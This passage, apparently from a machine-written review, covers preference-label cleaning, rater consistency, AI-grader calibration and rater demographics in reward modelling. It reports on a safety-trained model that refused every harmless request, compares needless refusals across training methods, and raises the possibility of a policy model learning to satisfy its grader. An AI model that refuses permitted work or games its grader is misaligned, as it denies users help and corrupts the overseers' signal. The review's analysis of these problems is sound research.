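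Later work has used models to find bad labels. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four public datasets, including one from Anthropic. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on each cleaned dataset and scored each model's answers with a separate reward model. The method with the highest average score on all four datasets removed a comparison when most of six existing reward models disagreed with its label. It raised the average score from 6.0 to 7.3 on Anthropic's dataset and from 6.3 to 8.5 on a safety dataset from Peking University. Flipping those labels instead of removing the comparisons lowered the score on the safety dataset to 3.2.

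This appears to contradict the 2020 result, but two other findings make it hard to credit the gains to cleaner labels. Removing only the labels that all six reward models rejected, which are a subset of those the best method removed, roughly halved the safety dataset's score. Keeping just the 6,000 most complex prompts, without checking any labels, beat the full data on three of the four datasets. Yeh and Li's filter also selects labels that match existing reward models' preferences, and another reward model then scores the outcome, so some of the improvement may be agreement among models.

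Earlier researchers had more success with flipping labels. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), the 20% of the data with the weakest measured preferences made the reward model worse, and flipping those labels improved it. Yeh and Li tried a version of this method, and on three of their four datasets it scored lower than no cleaning.

A label that fails an automated check may be right. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in Anthropic's dataset are noisy, and notes that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. Some of the flagged labels are probably careless mistakes, and others are reasonable choices on close comparisons.

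### Do raters have stable preferences?

All these filters compare a rater's answer with someone else's or a model's. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask instead whether raters would give the same answer twice. They argue that some ratings express no preference, because people answer survey questions even when they have no opinion, and that others depend on what the wording brings to mind.

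The study used two public datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies, sometimes rating the same exchange more than once. One person rated a reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. One gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

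Ghafouri and colleagues counted a gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent. By that measure, 20% of closely matched PRISM pairs and 36% of PluriHarms pairs were inconsistent. They also report that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of pairs. An appendix counts about 44,000 pairs, compared with 683 in the main analysis, so the 56% figure probably includes different replies to similar prompts, which can deserve different scores.

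PluriHarms didn't repeat prompts, so the consistency filter had to work indirectly. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and the team kept only the themes on which all three agreed. For each rater with at least five prompts in a theme, it calculated

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance across random sets of the same size from that rater

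A value near 1 means that the rater's scores varied as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts. The team then split the raters at the median, and the more consistent half rated prompts as more harmful, by 13 points on average. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in consistency, so a developer could not use them to screen for consistent raters.

To see how the filter affected labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. According to their appendix, 17 prompts flipped when only the consistent half voted, and 11 when only the inconsistent half did. The 18.6% could therefore be 17 out of about 91 prompts, or the combined 28 out of about 150. If it is the combined figure, filtering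 out inconsistent raters changed about 11% of the labels.

The filter may also remove careful raters. Someone who gives 20 to a question about how explosives work and 95 to a request for bomb-making instructions has widely varying scores within a theme, while someone who gives both 95 looks consistent. This could help explain why the "consistent" half was stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues instead interpret the pattern as evidence that unstable judgments tend to be permissive. They leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

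Repeating identical items is a cleaner test. The team suggests giving each rater at least 15 to 20 repeats, with at least 20 other items in between, which adds about 5% to 10% to the cost. The test needs no researcher labels, so a rater can pass while disagreeing with the developer about everything. It also can't show that a rater has understood the task, because someone who always chose the copied summary would pass.

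Two hypothetical raters could each agree with a researcher 61% of the time for different reasons. In this example, the researcher applies their own standard correctly 84% of the time. The first rater has a steady standard that differs from the researcher's on 30% of comparisons, and applies it correctly 90% of the time. The second shares the researcher's standard but applies it correctly only 66% of the time. A screening test based on the researcher's labels would reject both. If they labeled 20 items a second time, the first would repeat their earlier answer on about 16 and the second on about 11. Dismissing the second rater would mostly remove noise, but dismissing the first would remove a different view of what the model should do.

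## Calibrating AI graders to developer labels

Some developers replace raters with an AI grader, a language model that rates outputs by following written rules or a rubric (a list of criteria, often with points attached). Graders need calibration too. The developer writes the rules, has researchers or outside experts label a set of outputs, and runs the grader on the same set. Someone then reads the cases where the grader and the labels differ, and revises the grader's prompt or trains it further until it matches the labels well enough. The grader can then rate outputs in bulk. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small training run in which 50 training steps cost roughly $12 in grading, with each answer checked against about seven expert-written criteria.

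A developer doesn't have to hire or coach an AI grader, and the grader doesn't get tired or rush to finish a batch. But the developer still needs gold-standard items and has to decide ambiguous cases. Drift is also still a problem, because a new model may replace the grader and the outputs it grades keep changing.

A disadvantage of using a single grader is that it applies the same quirks to every output, whereas forty raters' individual quirks partly cancel out. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a grader looked for replies that agreed with users when they shouldn't have. It flagged 155 of 299 replies, while the majority of human annotators flagged 131. Collecting more labels from this grader would not remove its tendency to flag more replies than the annotators did.

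### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI researchers used a grader to teach a chatbot when and how to refuse. Their example policy covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, and assigned each request one of three ideal responses. A request for malware was to get a "hard refusal", meaning a brief apology and a statement that the chatbot can't help. A user who expressed a wish to self-harm was to get a "soft refusal", with empathy and gentle encouragement to seek help. The chatbot was to comply with harmless requests, including those that only mention a harmful subject.

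The team split the policy into 21 yes-or-no statements, called propositions, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". Rules then ranked combinations of these propositions. For the malware request, a refusal with a short apology ranked highest, a refusal that lectured the user ranked lower, and working malware ranked last. The researchers had noticed that models answer narrow questions more accurately than they rate a whole answer against a long policy. The BeaverTails team had reached a similar conclusion about human raters.

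For each answer, the grader estimates the probability that each proposition is true. The team added a weighted sum of these estimates to the score from an ordinary reward model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) + w₁φ₁(x, y) + … + w_Nφ_N(x, y)

Here r is the score from a reward model trained only on human judgments of helpfulness, each φ is a number based on the grader's estimates, and each w is a weight. N was between 18 and 23, depending on the ideal response. To set the weights, the team had a model write four answers of varying quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. Whenever the rules ranked answer A above answer B, the loss was

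max(0, 1 + R(B) − R(A))

The loss falls to zero once A leads by at least 1. Suppose the helpfulness model scores the malware at 2.0 and the clean refusal at 0.5. The loss is then 2.5, so the grader's part of the reward has to close the gap of 1.5 and put the refusal ahead by 1.

The researchers needed human work mainly to calibrate the grader. They labeled 518 answers themselves, marking which propositions were true of each, and revised the grader's prompts by hand to fix its mistakes. The largest grader, comparable in size to GPT-4, averaged 93.6% accuracy across the propositions. Three smaller ones averaged 74.8%, 68.1% and 43.8%.

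The 93.6% probably overstates accuracy, because Mu and colleagues measured it on the same labels they had used to tune the prompts. They had set aside 167 of the 518 answers as a test set, but their reported margins of error are consistent with using all 518. Accuracy can also look high when a proposition is rarely true. On threatening language, the smallest grader scored 2.9% and the next smallest 97.6%, which is what would happen if about 3% of the answers were threatening and the smallest grader nearly always answered yes while the next nearly always answered no. The largest grader's 99.6% would then be only about two points better than always answering no. It scored 82.9% on whether an answer was complete and accurate, which takes more judgment.

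### Why OpenAI relied less on raters

Mu and colleagues argue that human safety labels are expensive, go out of date when the policy changes, and depend on instructions that are hard to convey. A correction to a grader's prompt applies to all the data at once, whereas a change to raters' instructions can mean discarding labels and collecting new ones.

They also found that raters used their own preferences when the instructions didn't cover a case. In one experiment, some raters favored answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people elsewhere. The grader's rules for soft refusals settled this in favor of answers that listed no resources. An American rater could reasonably object to that rule, but the grader just applies it.

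Another failure came from the mix of answers raters compared. The first model trained on human safety labels refused every harmless request in the evaluation. The researchers had asked raters to collect varied answers but hadn't specified how often to include a needless refusal. Only a third of the harmless prompts had one among their answers, so the data contained three times as many examples of good refusals as bad ones. The team added refusals by hand and trained the model again.

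Members of the research team then compared the models' answers without knowing which model had written each one.

| Safety training | No disallowed content | Answered harmless requests | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness labels only) | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human labels, after the correction | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, so it treats unsafe answers and needless refusals as equally important. A developer more worried about unsafe answers might prefer the model trained on human labels. The rule-based model's lead of 1.3 points over the model with no safety training is close to the lead's standard error of about 1.1. There is stronger evidence that rules led to fewer needless refusals than human labels did. Inexperience doesn't explain that gap, since the raters had labeled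 similar prompts for several months. But the evaluators knew the policy well and judged by it, so their verdicts don't show whether users would have agreed with the policy.

Mu and colleagues expect the method to work less well for tasks such as judging an essay, where quality is hard to break down into explicit rules.

### Criteria that change during grading

OpenAI's researchers began with an agreed policy, but the nine people observed in *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), all of whom build products with language models, calibrated graders without one. The participants used EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and writes several candidate checks for each, either as code or as a prompt for a grader. Users mark outputs good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that best match their marks. Most participants worked on a model that identified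 up to three well-known people or things in a tweet and described them.

Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they also worked out their criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift". Five participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of failure, and they also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two first rejected any output that listed something other than a proper noun, then decided that most of the items being proper nouns was enough. One of the two twice mentioned giving a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades.

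Participants also understood the same criterion differently. Two had a rule against hashtags, but one wanted the model to ignore "#Nike" altogether, while the other wanted it to list Nike without the symbol. EvalGen gave both a check that searched for the "#" character, which matched the second participant's grades but not the first's. More grading could not have fixed this mismatch, because none of the candidate checks tested what the first participant meant.

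Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever stop changing, since people adapt them to the outputs they see and a new model produces different outputs. Their study can't confirm this, because participants had at most 40 minutes with an unfamiliar task. But it shows a problem with labeling a gold set in one pass. If a researcher's standard changes halfway through and the change affects 10% of items, a grader that applies the final standard perfectly will disagree with 5% of the labels. Tuning the grader to match those labels would make it worse, so the researcher should relabel the earlier items.

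### Pass marks for graders

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) chose a grader for detecting lies with something close to a screening test. Two annotators labeled 60 items and settled their disagreements. Half the items were for developing the grading prompt, and the annotators labeled the other half only after the prompt was final. On both halves, a candidate grader needed a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.70, and no more than 15% of the lies it reported could be false alarms. Only GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 passed.

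The second half matters because each revision gives a prompt another chance to pass by luck. If lies and honest answers are equally common, a kappa of 0.70 requires 26 matches out of 30. A prompt whose true agreement rate is 80% has a 26% chance of reaching that. If a researcher tried ten such prompts with independent errors, there would be a 95% chance that at least one passed. Prompts for the same model share many errors, so the real chance is lower, but the winning prompt's score will still tend to be too high.

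A grader can also have a high raw agreement rate without detecting any errors. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a grader judged whether responses described something faithfully and agreed with the researchers on 102 of 105. It called every response faithful, including the three that the researchers considered inaccurate, so its kappa was zero.

In *SHARD*, Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot rewrite its answers to sensitive questions, then trained it on the rewrites that an AI grader rated more helpful than the originals. On a sample of 50 comparisons, the grader agreed with the majority of crowdworkers 75.5% of the time on helpfulness and 81.6% on harmlessness, each with a standard error of about 6 points. The harmlessness figure is especially weak evidence because the grader called at least 90% of comparisons a tie in the main tests, so its agreement with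 crowdworkers may mostly reflect how often they also saw no difference.

The model's outputs also change during training, so a grader that was accurate at the start may not stay accurate. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) checked for this by sampling 100 answers from ten points in a training run. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 89.3% of 664 rubric items, with a kappa of 0.76. This average could still hide a decline in agreement toward the end of the run, when the model has had the most training to satisfy the grader.

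Other projects take their reference labels from models. To choose a grader for training, *Eat Your Precision* (2026) compared five candidates with the majority judgment of GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 on 40 answers. This saves people's time, but if the three reference models share a bias, the test will favor a grader that shares it.

### Experts as the reference

In specialized fields, developers may ask professionals to set the grading standard, as physicians did for HealthBench (2025), a test of AI models' answers to health questions. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI applied a similar method to law and finance in *PRBench*. They recruited 182 professionals to write 1,100 tasks and 19,356 yes-or-no criteria, weighted from −10 to 10. Other experts reviewed the criteria and accepted 93.9% of them.

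To choose a grader, the team compared three models with two experts on 101 tasks. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini each had an average kappa of about 0.60 with the experts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had 0.54. The two experts had a kappa of 0.59 with each other, so by this measure the two best graders could stand in for an expert.

That is a modest standard, though. If answers met about half the criteria, a kappa of 0.59 would mean the experts disagreed on about a fifth of them, even though the team had asked for criteria that most readers would judge the same way.

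Using an AI grader doesn't fix an unclear category. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.52 between its grader and an expert on a category about how models respond to disagreement, compared with 0.54 between two experts. The similar figures suggest that the category was hard for both the grader and the experts to apply.

The grader used to train a model may also be weaker than the one used to evaluate it. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026), which describes a medical model, used a grader with 8 billion parameters for training and GPT-4.1 for its HealthBench results. On 200 items labeled by doctors, GPT-4.1 agreed with the doctors more often than the smaller grader did. Cost is a likely reason for training with the smaller grader, since training requires far more grading than a final test.

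### Where the rubric gives no answer

A rubric might require answers to be accurate and brief without specifying how much accuracy to give up for brevity. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) gave six graders 1,345 comparisons with such conflicts, where the rubric supported neither answer. The graders still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of cases, depending on the model, although they had correctly judged every comparison where one answer was better overall or the two were equal. Better reasoning helped graders apply the rules but couldn't supply a trade-off that the rubric left out.

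OpenAI's raters in 2020 had similar gaps in their instructions, but they could ask a researcher, and their questions helped improve the instructions. When an AI grader just picks a response, the developer doesn't learn about the gap. If the grader's choices happen to match the researchers' labels, it will look well calibrated until a new model replaces it and chooses differently in those cases.

Details that should be irrelevant can also affect a grader's verdict. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of rating scales while keeping the description of each level. After the scores were converted back, agreement did not improve in any of 35 combinations of grader and benchmark, and the overall pattern showed that graders responded to the numbers as well as the descriptions. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found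 that a verdict on one criterion can depend on which other criteria are in the prompt. A validation result therefore applies to a particular prompt, and adding a criterion later is a reason to repeat the test.

### Values from pretraining

When the rules leave room for interpretation, a grader may rely on tendencies from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text before it is trained on ratings. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found such tendencies even in reward models trained on preference data. They had ten reward models, built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom,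 and Gemma-based models to words about love and relationships.

The team then trained its own reward models on both base models, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. In tests with different amounts of data, mitigating the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both others after 100,000. OpenAI trained its last reward model in the 2020 project on only about 65,000 comparisons, so some of that model's preferences may have come from the starting model instead of the raters.

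One-word answers are a narrow test, and the models the team trained had only 2 to 3 billion parameters. A preference for "love" over "freedom" would probably have little effect on whether a grader detects an apology. It could matter more when a grader chooses the "better" of two answers about whether to leave home for a job. Developers can revise the prompt to specify what the grader should prefer in such cases, but this doesn't change the underlying model.

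Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, compared 23 models' judgments of politeness, intimacy and offensiveness with ratings from 971 people. Without demographic instructions, the models best matched White and college-educated raters. The average gap between their match with White raters and with Black raters was 0.089 for models that had only been pretrained and 0.047 for versions trained to follow instructions, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The larger gap before instruction training suggests that pretraining contributed to it. Telling models to judge as a member of a particular group did not reliably help, because it tended to move their ratings closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minority groups.

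Developers can test for some of these biases directly. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in political conflicts, used Claude Opus 4.5 as its grader and did not evaluate any other Anthropic models. This kept the grader from favoring its own writing, a bias for which *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites evidence. *Poli-Bias* also repeated the grading with another company's model and hid the countries' names. The rankings of the tested models stayed consistent, and hiding the names barely changed the scores. A second grader can reveal a bias that only the first has. Hiding the names can also reveal a bias toward particular countries that both graders share.

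These checks need repeating when the grader changes. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research on selecting students in which the size and even the direction of bias differed between versions of a model. A newer grader could match the gold labels as often as the old one but have the opposite bias on cases the gold set doesn't cover.

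## Whether calibration makes rater demographics matter less

Raters of different ages, sexes, politics or nationalities may judge the same answer differently. The hypothesis is that calibration weakens this effect, because the more closely raters follow the developer's standard, the less they rely on their own. If so, a developer that calibrates its raters well would gain little from hiring a demographically representative pool.

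Suppose two groups of raters choose between a blunt answer and a gentle one. A simple version of the hypothesis is

G = (1 − s)(p₁ − p₂)

If one group chooses the blunt answer in 60% of the comparisons that the standard doesn't settle and the other group does so in 40%, the overall gap between the groups is 20 points with no standard and 2 points with a standard that settles 90% of comparisons.

This assumes that the standard is as likely to settle the comparisons that divide the groups as any others. Suppose instead that the groups differ on only a tenth of comparisons, where one group chooses the blunt answer 90% of the time and the other 10%. Their overall gap is 8 points. A standard that settles only the other nine-tenths fixes most of the labels but leaves the gap at 8 points, because it doesn't reach the comparisons that divide the groups.

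The hypothesis can hold even if the standard isn't neutral. If the guidelines happen to match one group's views, good calibration will make both groups give that group's answers.

### Detailed guidelines against personal opinion

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues tested how far written guidelines can replace personal judgment. They randomly assigned 60 Mechanical Turk workers in the UK to three groups of 20. Everyone labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Annotators in an earlier project had disagreed about every post.

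| Group | What workers received | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | A question about whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, with a brief definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | The same question, with full guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

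Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two people, corrected for chance. It is low in the opinion group despite 74% raw agreement because workers used one label about four times as often as the other, a ratio inferred from the two figures.

A brief definition did not bring workers' ratings closer together, so the detail in the guidelines probably mattered most. But the guidelines group, unlike the short-definition group, was also asked to disregard personal feelings, which may explain some of the difference.

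Röttger and colleagues recruited ten men and ten women for each group to encourage disagreement, assuming that men would disagree more with women than with other men. They didn't report results by gender, but their agreement rates limit how much men and women could have disagreed. A group of 20 contains 190 pairs, 100 of which pair a man with a woman. With detailed guidelines, the average pair disagreed on 6.3% of posts. Even if every disagreement had been between a man and a woman, those pairs would have disagreed on only about 12% of posts on average. In the opinion group, they could have disagreed on up to about 50%.

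The guidelines therefore left much less room for a gender gap. But they may not have reduced an actual gap, because men and women may have given similar labels in all three groups.

It is also unclear whether the result carries over to comparisons between chatbot answers. Choosing the better of two answers leaves more room for personal judgment, and the calibrated raters in BeaverTails agreed much less often on such choices than on a yes-or-no safety label.

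### OpenAI's unscreened raters

OpenAI's InstructGPT team checked whether its results depended on the raters it had selected. It hired a separate group from the same vendors without a screening test and kept their labels out of the training data. Ouyang and colleagues report that these raters agreed with each other 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time, compared with 72.6 ± 1.5% for the screened raters. The unscreened raters also ranked the models in a similar order, with every InstructGPT model well ahead of the GPT-3 baselines.

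Oddly, the unscreened group agreed more. Perhaps its comparisons were easier, since those raters judged models only for evaluation. Either way, the screening test didn't produce unusually high agreement among the people who passed it.

In a further test, the team divided the screened raters into five groups, trained a reward model on the labels of four, and tested it on the fifth. The model predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters whose labels it was trained on and 69.6% of those made by the left-out group. Corrected for guessing, those rates are 0.45 and 0.39, so the model had learned mostly what the raters had in common and only a little about particular raters.

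These results are weak evidence about demographics. Screened and unscreened raters came from the same vendors, so they probably had similar backgrounds and would have given similar labels whether or not background affects labeling. OpenAI's survey of its raters covered demographics, but it was anonymous, so nobody can match the responses to the labels.

The choice between models was also too easy to reveal much about values. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time. If 7% of prompts were sensitive, as in the reward model's training data, a group that always chose GPT-3 on those prompts but otherwise shared this preference would still choose InstructGPT about 79% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues call for more work on broader groups of users and on prompts where people disagree about what the model should do.

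### How much of the variation demographics explain

Calibration can remove a demographic effect only if there is one. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) measured this effect in ten sets of ratings of subjective qualities such as toxicity and politeness. They used regression to separate variation due to raters' attributes from variation due to the text. The table shows five of the ten sets, including two from POPQUORN, a dataset of ratings by Americans.

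| Judgment | Rater attributes | Text | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an action is acceptable (volunteers in 87 countries) | 0.5% | 50.8% | 48.7% |
| Politeness of emails (POPQUORN) | 1.4% | 44.0% | 54.6% |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments (POPQUORN) | 2.9% | 29.0% | 68.1% |
| Irony in social media posts | 9.1% | 19.8% | 71.1% |
| Toxicity of social media posts | 10.6% | 24.3% | 65.1% |

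The toxicity figure is the highest of the ten, perhaps partly because that dataset also recorded raters' attitudes and habits. By comparison, Hu and Collier found that similar attributes explained 72% of the variation in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election. Someone's background predicts their vote much better than it predicts whether they will find a comment offensive.

A small share of the variation can still matter in training. If two equal groups account for 2.9% of the variation, their average ratings are about a third of a standard deviation apart. Individual differences outweigh that gap when one person rates one comment, but they average out over many raters. In the average of about 24 raters from the same group, the group's shared tendency would be as large as the remaining noise.

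But some group differences disappear when raters compare outputs. A group that finds everything slightly more offensive will usually still prefer the same output as other groups. A reward model trained on comparisons would change if groups cared about different things in different texts, but the regression cannot detect this because it gives each attribute the same effect on every text.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to predict how individual people would rate a text, using about 147,000 ratings from 2,614 people. The model's input was the text alone, the text with the rater's age, gender, race and education, or the text with an ID number for the rater.

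For raters who were also in the training data, the attributes improved predictions a little and the ID number improved them much more. For new raters, predictions from the text and attributes were almost no better than predictions from the text alone. The team traced the small improvement for known raters mainly to people with a unique combination of attributes, which worked like an ID number. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of toxicity ratings, also found no significant gain from adding demographic groups to models of individual raters.

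A developer therefore learns little from a new rater's age, gender, race and education about how that person will label. The groups' averages can still differ, but a modest gap between groups barely helps to predict an individual's labels. The 2025 study covered only raters in the United States and left out politics and nationality.

Looking at one attribute at a time can also hide differences, because opposite effects in different groups can cancel out. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) found no clear effect of gender alone on ratings of chatbot safety, and little effect of race. But women reported fewer safety problems than men among Asian raters, and more among White and South Asian raters.

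### Training models on different groups' ratings

Two recent experiments trained models on different groups' ratings. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany for *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. Participants scored answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. They received definitions of these qualities but were otherwise free to use their own judgment.

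In the team's regression, men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages probably describe odds, not points on the five-point scale. The team then trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups, repeated this with seven base models, and had GPT-4o-mini score the results.

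| Ratings used for training | Quality scored | Difference between the models |
|---|---|---|
| Women's instead of men's | Toxicity | 3.5 points lower |
| Liberals' instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | 4.9 points higher |
| White instead of Black participants' | Emotional awareness | 4.6 points higher |

All three differences were statistically significant but fairly small. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by about 24 points compared with no training, so the choice between women's and men's ratings affected toxicity about a seventh as much.

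The emotional-awareness result is surprising because Black participants gave higher scores for that quality, yet the model trained on their ratings scored lower. Ali and colleagues attribute such shifts to fundamental differences in how groups judge emotional quality. Alternatively, people who found most answers emotionally aware may have given the model fewer bad examples to learn from.

Agreement within each group was also low, with Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity ranging from 0.33 to 0.44, so a model trained on conservatives' ratings did not learn a single conservative view. How the team handled disagreement had a larger effect than gender did. Training on the majority vote instead of all the ratings reduced the improvement in toxicity from 24 points to 16. But voting also left far fewer examples to train on, which could explain much of that loss.

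Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, instead changed the mix of raters in PRISM, the public dataset of scores for chatbot replies. They drew a panel of 145 people by sortition, the random selection with quotas used to form citizens' assemblies. The panel roughly matched US adults on seven attributes, including age, education, religion and ethnicity. A second version kept all 1,394 raters but weighted each by their chance of joining such a panel.

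The team trained Llama models on each version and on the full, unweighted data. GPT-5.2 then ranked the models' answers to 3,000 questions by how well they followed 75 principles, which came from about 1,000 US adults who proposed and voted on rules for AI. Among the 8-billion-parameter models, the one trained on the panel version beat the one trained on the full data 61.8% of the time. The one trained on the weighted version beat the full-data model only 52.0% of the time, with a 95% interval from 50.6% to 53.4%.

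Demographic balance probably explains little of the panel's lead. As Sana and colleagues prove, averaging the training loss over all possible panels gives exactly the weighted loss:

average of L(panel) = (1/k) × (π₁L₁ + π₂L₂ + … + πₙLₙ)

Here k is the size of the panel, πᵢ is rater i's chance of selection, and Lᵢ is the average loss on that rater's comparisons. The two versions therefore represent the same mix of people on average. If the mix had caused the improvement, weighting should have helped about as much as drawing a panel.

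Repetition could explain some of the rest. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the one trained on the panel's 5,737 comparisons went through them about 20 times, compared with twice for the full data. When the team trained the panel model for fewer steps, the ranking of the models stayed the same, with slightly smaller gaps. But this check still compared a small dataset with a large one, and the main comparison had no randomly chosen panel of the same size. These particular 145 people may also have given unusually good results by chance.

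The weighted version's 2-point lead over an even split is therefore a better estimate of the effect of demographic balance. Even 2 points may be too high, because the weighting also stopped people who had rated more replies from having more influence.

Neither experiment trained raters to match a developer's answers, so both estimate the effect of demographics without close calibration. The effects were real but small, so there is less for calibration to remove. They could be larger on controversial questions. Elle (2025) found in *Reward Model Perspectives* that reward models matched several demographic groups' opinions on such topics poorly and could systematically reward harmful stereotypes. Some of this may come from the pretraining of the underlying language models rather than from the raters.

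### Cases that calibration doesn't reach

Raters use their own judgment where guidelines leave gaps, and Röttger and colleagues expect some subjectivity to persist even where the guidelines are explicit. They cite hate speech research in which targeted prompts reduced but did not eliminate racial bias in the labels. They recommend a demographically diverse group of annotators even when the goal is to apply a single standard.

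A diverse group may also help a developer find gaps in its instructions, because raters ask only about cases they find doubtful. Some of OpenAI's raters favored giving a US hotline number in answers about self-harm. A rater in Manila would notice that the number is useless in the Philippines.

Group differences can also persist on topics that few or no gold-standard items cover. Suppose 2% of comparisons involve religion and the developer draws 100 gold items at random. There is a 13% chance that none involves religion, and the average is two. A rater who disagrees with the researchers on two items loses only two points out of 100 and will probably keep the job. But 100,000 training comparisons would include about 2,000 on religion, which may be enough for a reward model to learn a view that most of the raters share.

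A developer can reduce this risk by choosing gold items by topic and reporting agreement separately for each topic. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection of 350 chatbot conversations, of which nearly 22% are about race, 14% about politics and 10% about gender. A set like that has enough items about race for a developer to see whether raters depart from the developer's standard on that topic in particular.

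### When the screening test changes the pool

A screening test can change the demographic makeup of the rater pool even if the developer never looks at candidates' demographics. Suppose two equally large groups apply. Members of group A agree with researchers 80% of the time on average and members of group B 72%, with a standard deviation of 5 points in each group. If scores follow a normal curve, a 75% cutoff passes 84% of group A and 27% of group B, so group A outnumbers group B about three to one in the rater pool.

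Group B could be just as careful as group A. If both groups make equally few mistakes by their own standards and group A shares the researchers' standard, the noise model for agreement rates gives group B a score of 72% when its standard differs from the researchers' on about 13% of comparisons.

Before screening, labels on those disputed comparisons would split evenly, and the reward model would score the two outputs about equally. If the screened pool had three raters from group A for each one from the other group, and everyone followed their own group's view, the model would score group A's choice higher by log 3, or about 1.1. A developer that wants the researchers' standard would count this as a success, but its labels would now depend on which raters passed the test.

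Screening can also hide how much the groups differ. The members of group B who pass are those who agree most with the researchers, and their average agreement is about 78%, compared with 81% for those who pass from group A. The gap between the groups has fallen from 8 points to just over 3, although no one's views have changed. A developer that measured demographic differences only among its raters might conclude that demographics hardly matter, because the test had excluded most of the people who would have shown otherwise.

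The example assumes a large difference between groups, which accounts for 39% of the variation in candidates' agreement rates. If the groups averaged 77% and 75%, the difference would account for about 4% of the variation, and the same cutoff would produce a pool split 57% to 43%. The 4% figure is closer to what Hu and Collier found, although they measured variation in ratings, not in agreement with researchers. A short test would also weaken the effect, because luck would help some of group B pass and cause some of group A to fail. If the original averages and spread describe candidates' true agreement rates, a 50-item test would produce a pool split about two to one.

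InstructGPT's screening test measured how often candidates agreed with researchers about sensitive speech, where group differences seem more likely than on most tasks. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographics, so it tried to keep the pool balanced by also considering which cultural groups candidates knew well. The balance would still depend on who applied and who failed the test.

### Testing calibration and demographics together

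None of these studies measured how calibration changes the effect of rater demographics. Röttger and colleagues came closest, because they varied the guidelines and had equal numbers of men and women in each group. They published their labels, so other researchers could calculate the gender gap with and without detailed guidelines. The estimate would be imprecise, because each group had only ten men and ten women. If individuals' rates of calling posts hateful had a standard deviation of 10 points, the gap between men and women in one group would have a standard error of about 4.5 points.

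In a better experiment, researchers would recruit a few hundred people from each of several demographic groups and randomly assign half of each group to full calibration, with guidelines, gold items and feedback. Everyone would then rate the same answers, including some on topics the calibration left out. If the hypothesis is right, the gaps between groups should be smaller among the calibrated raters, at least on the topics the calibration covered. The researchers would need to keep people who did badly, because dismissing them would mix the effect of coaching with the effect of selection.

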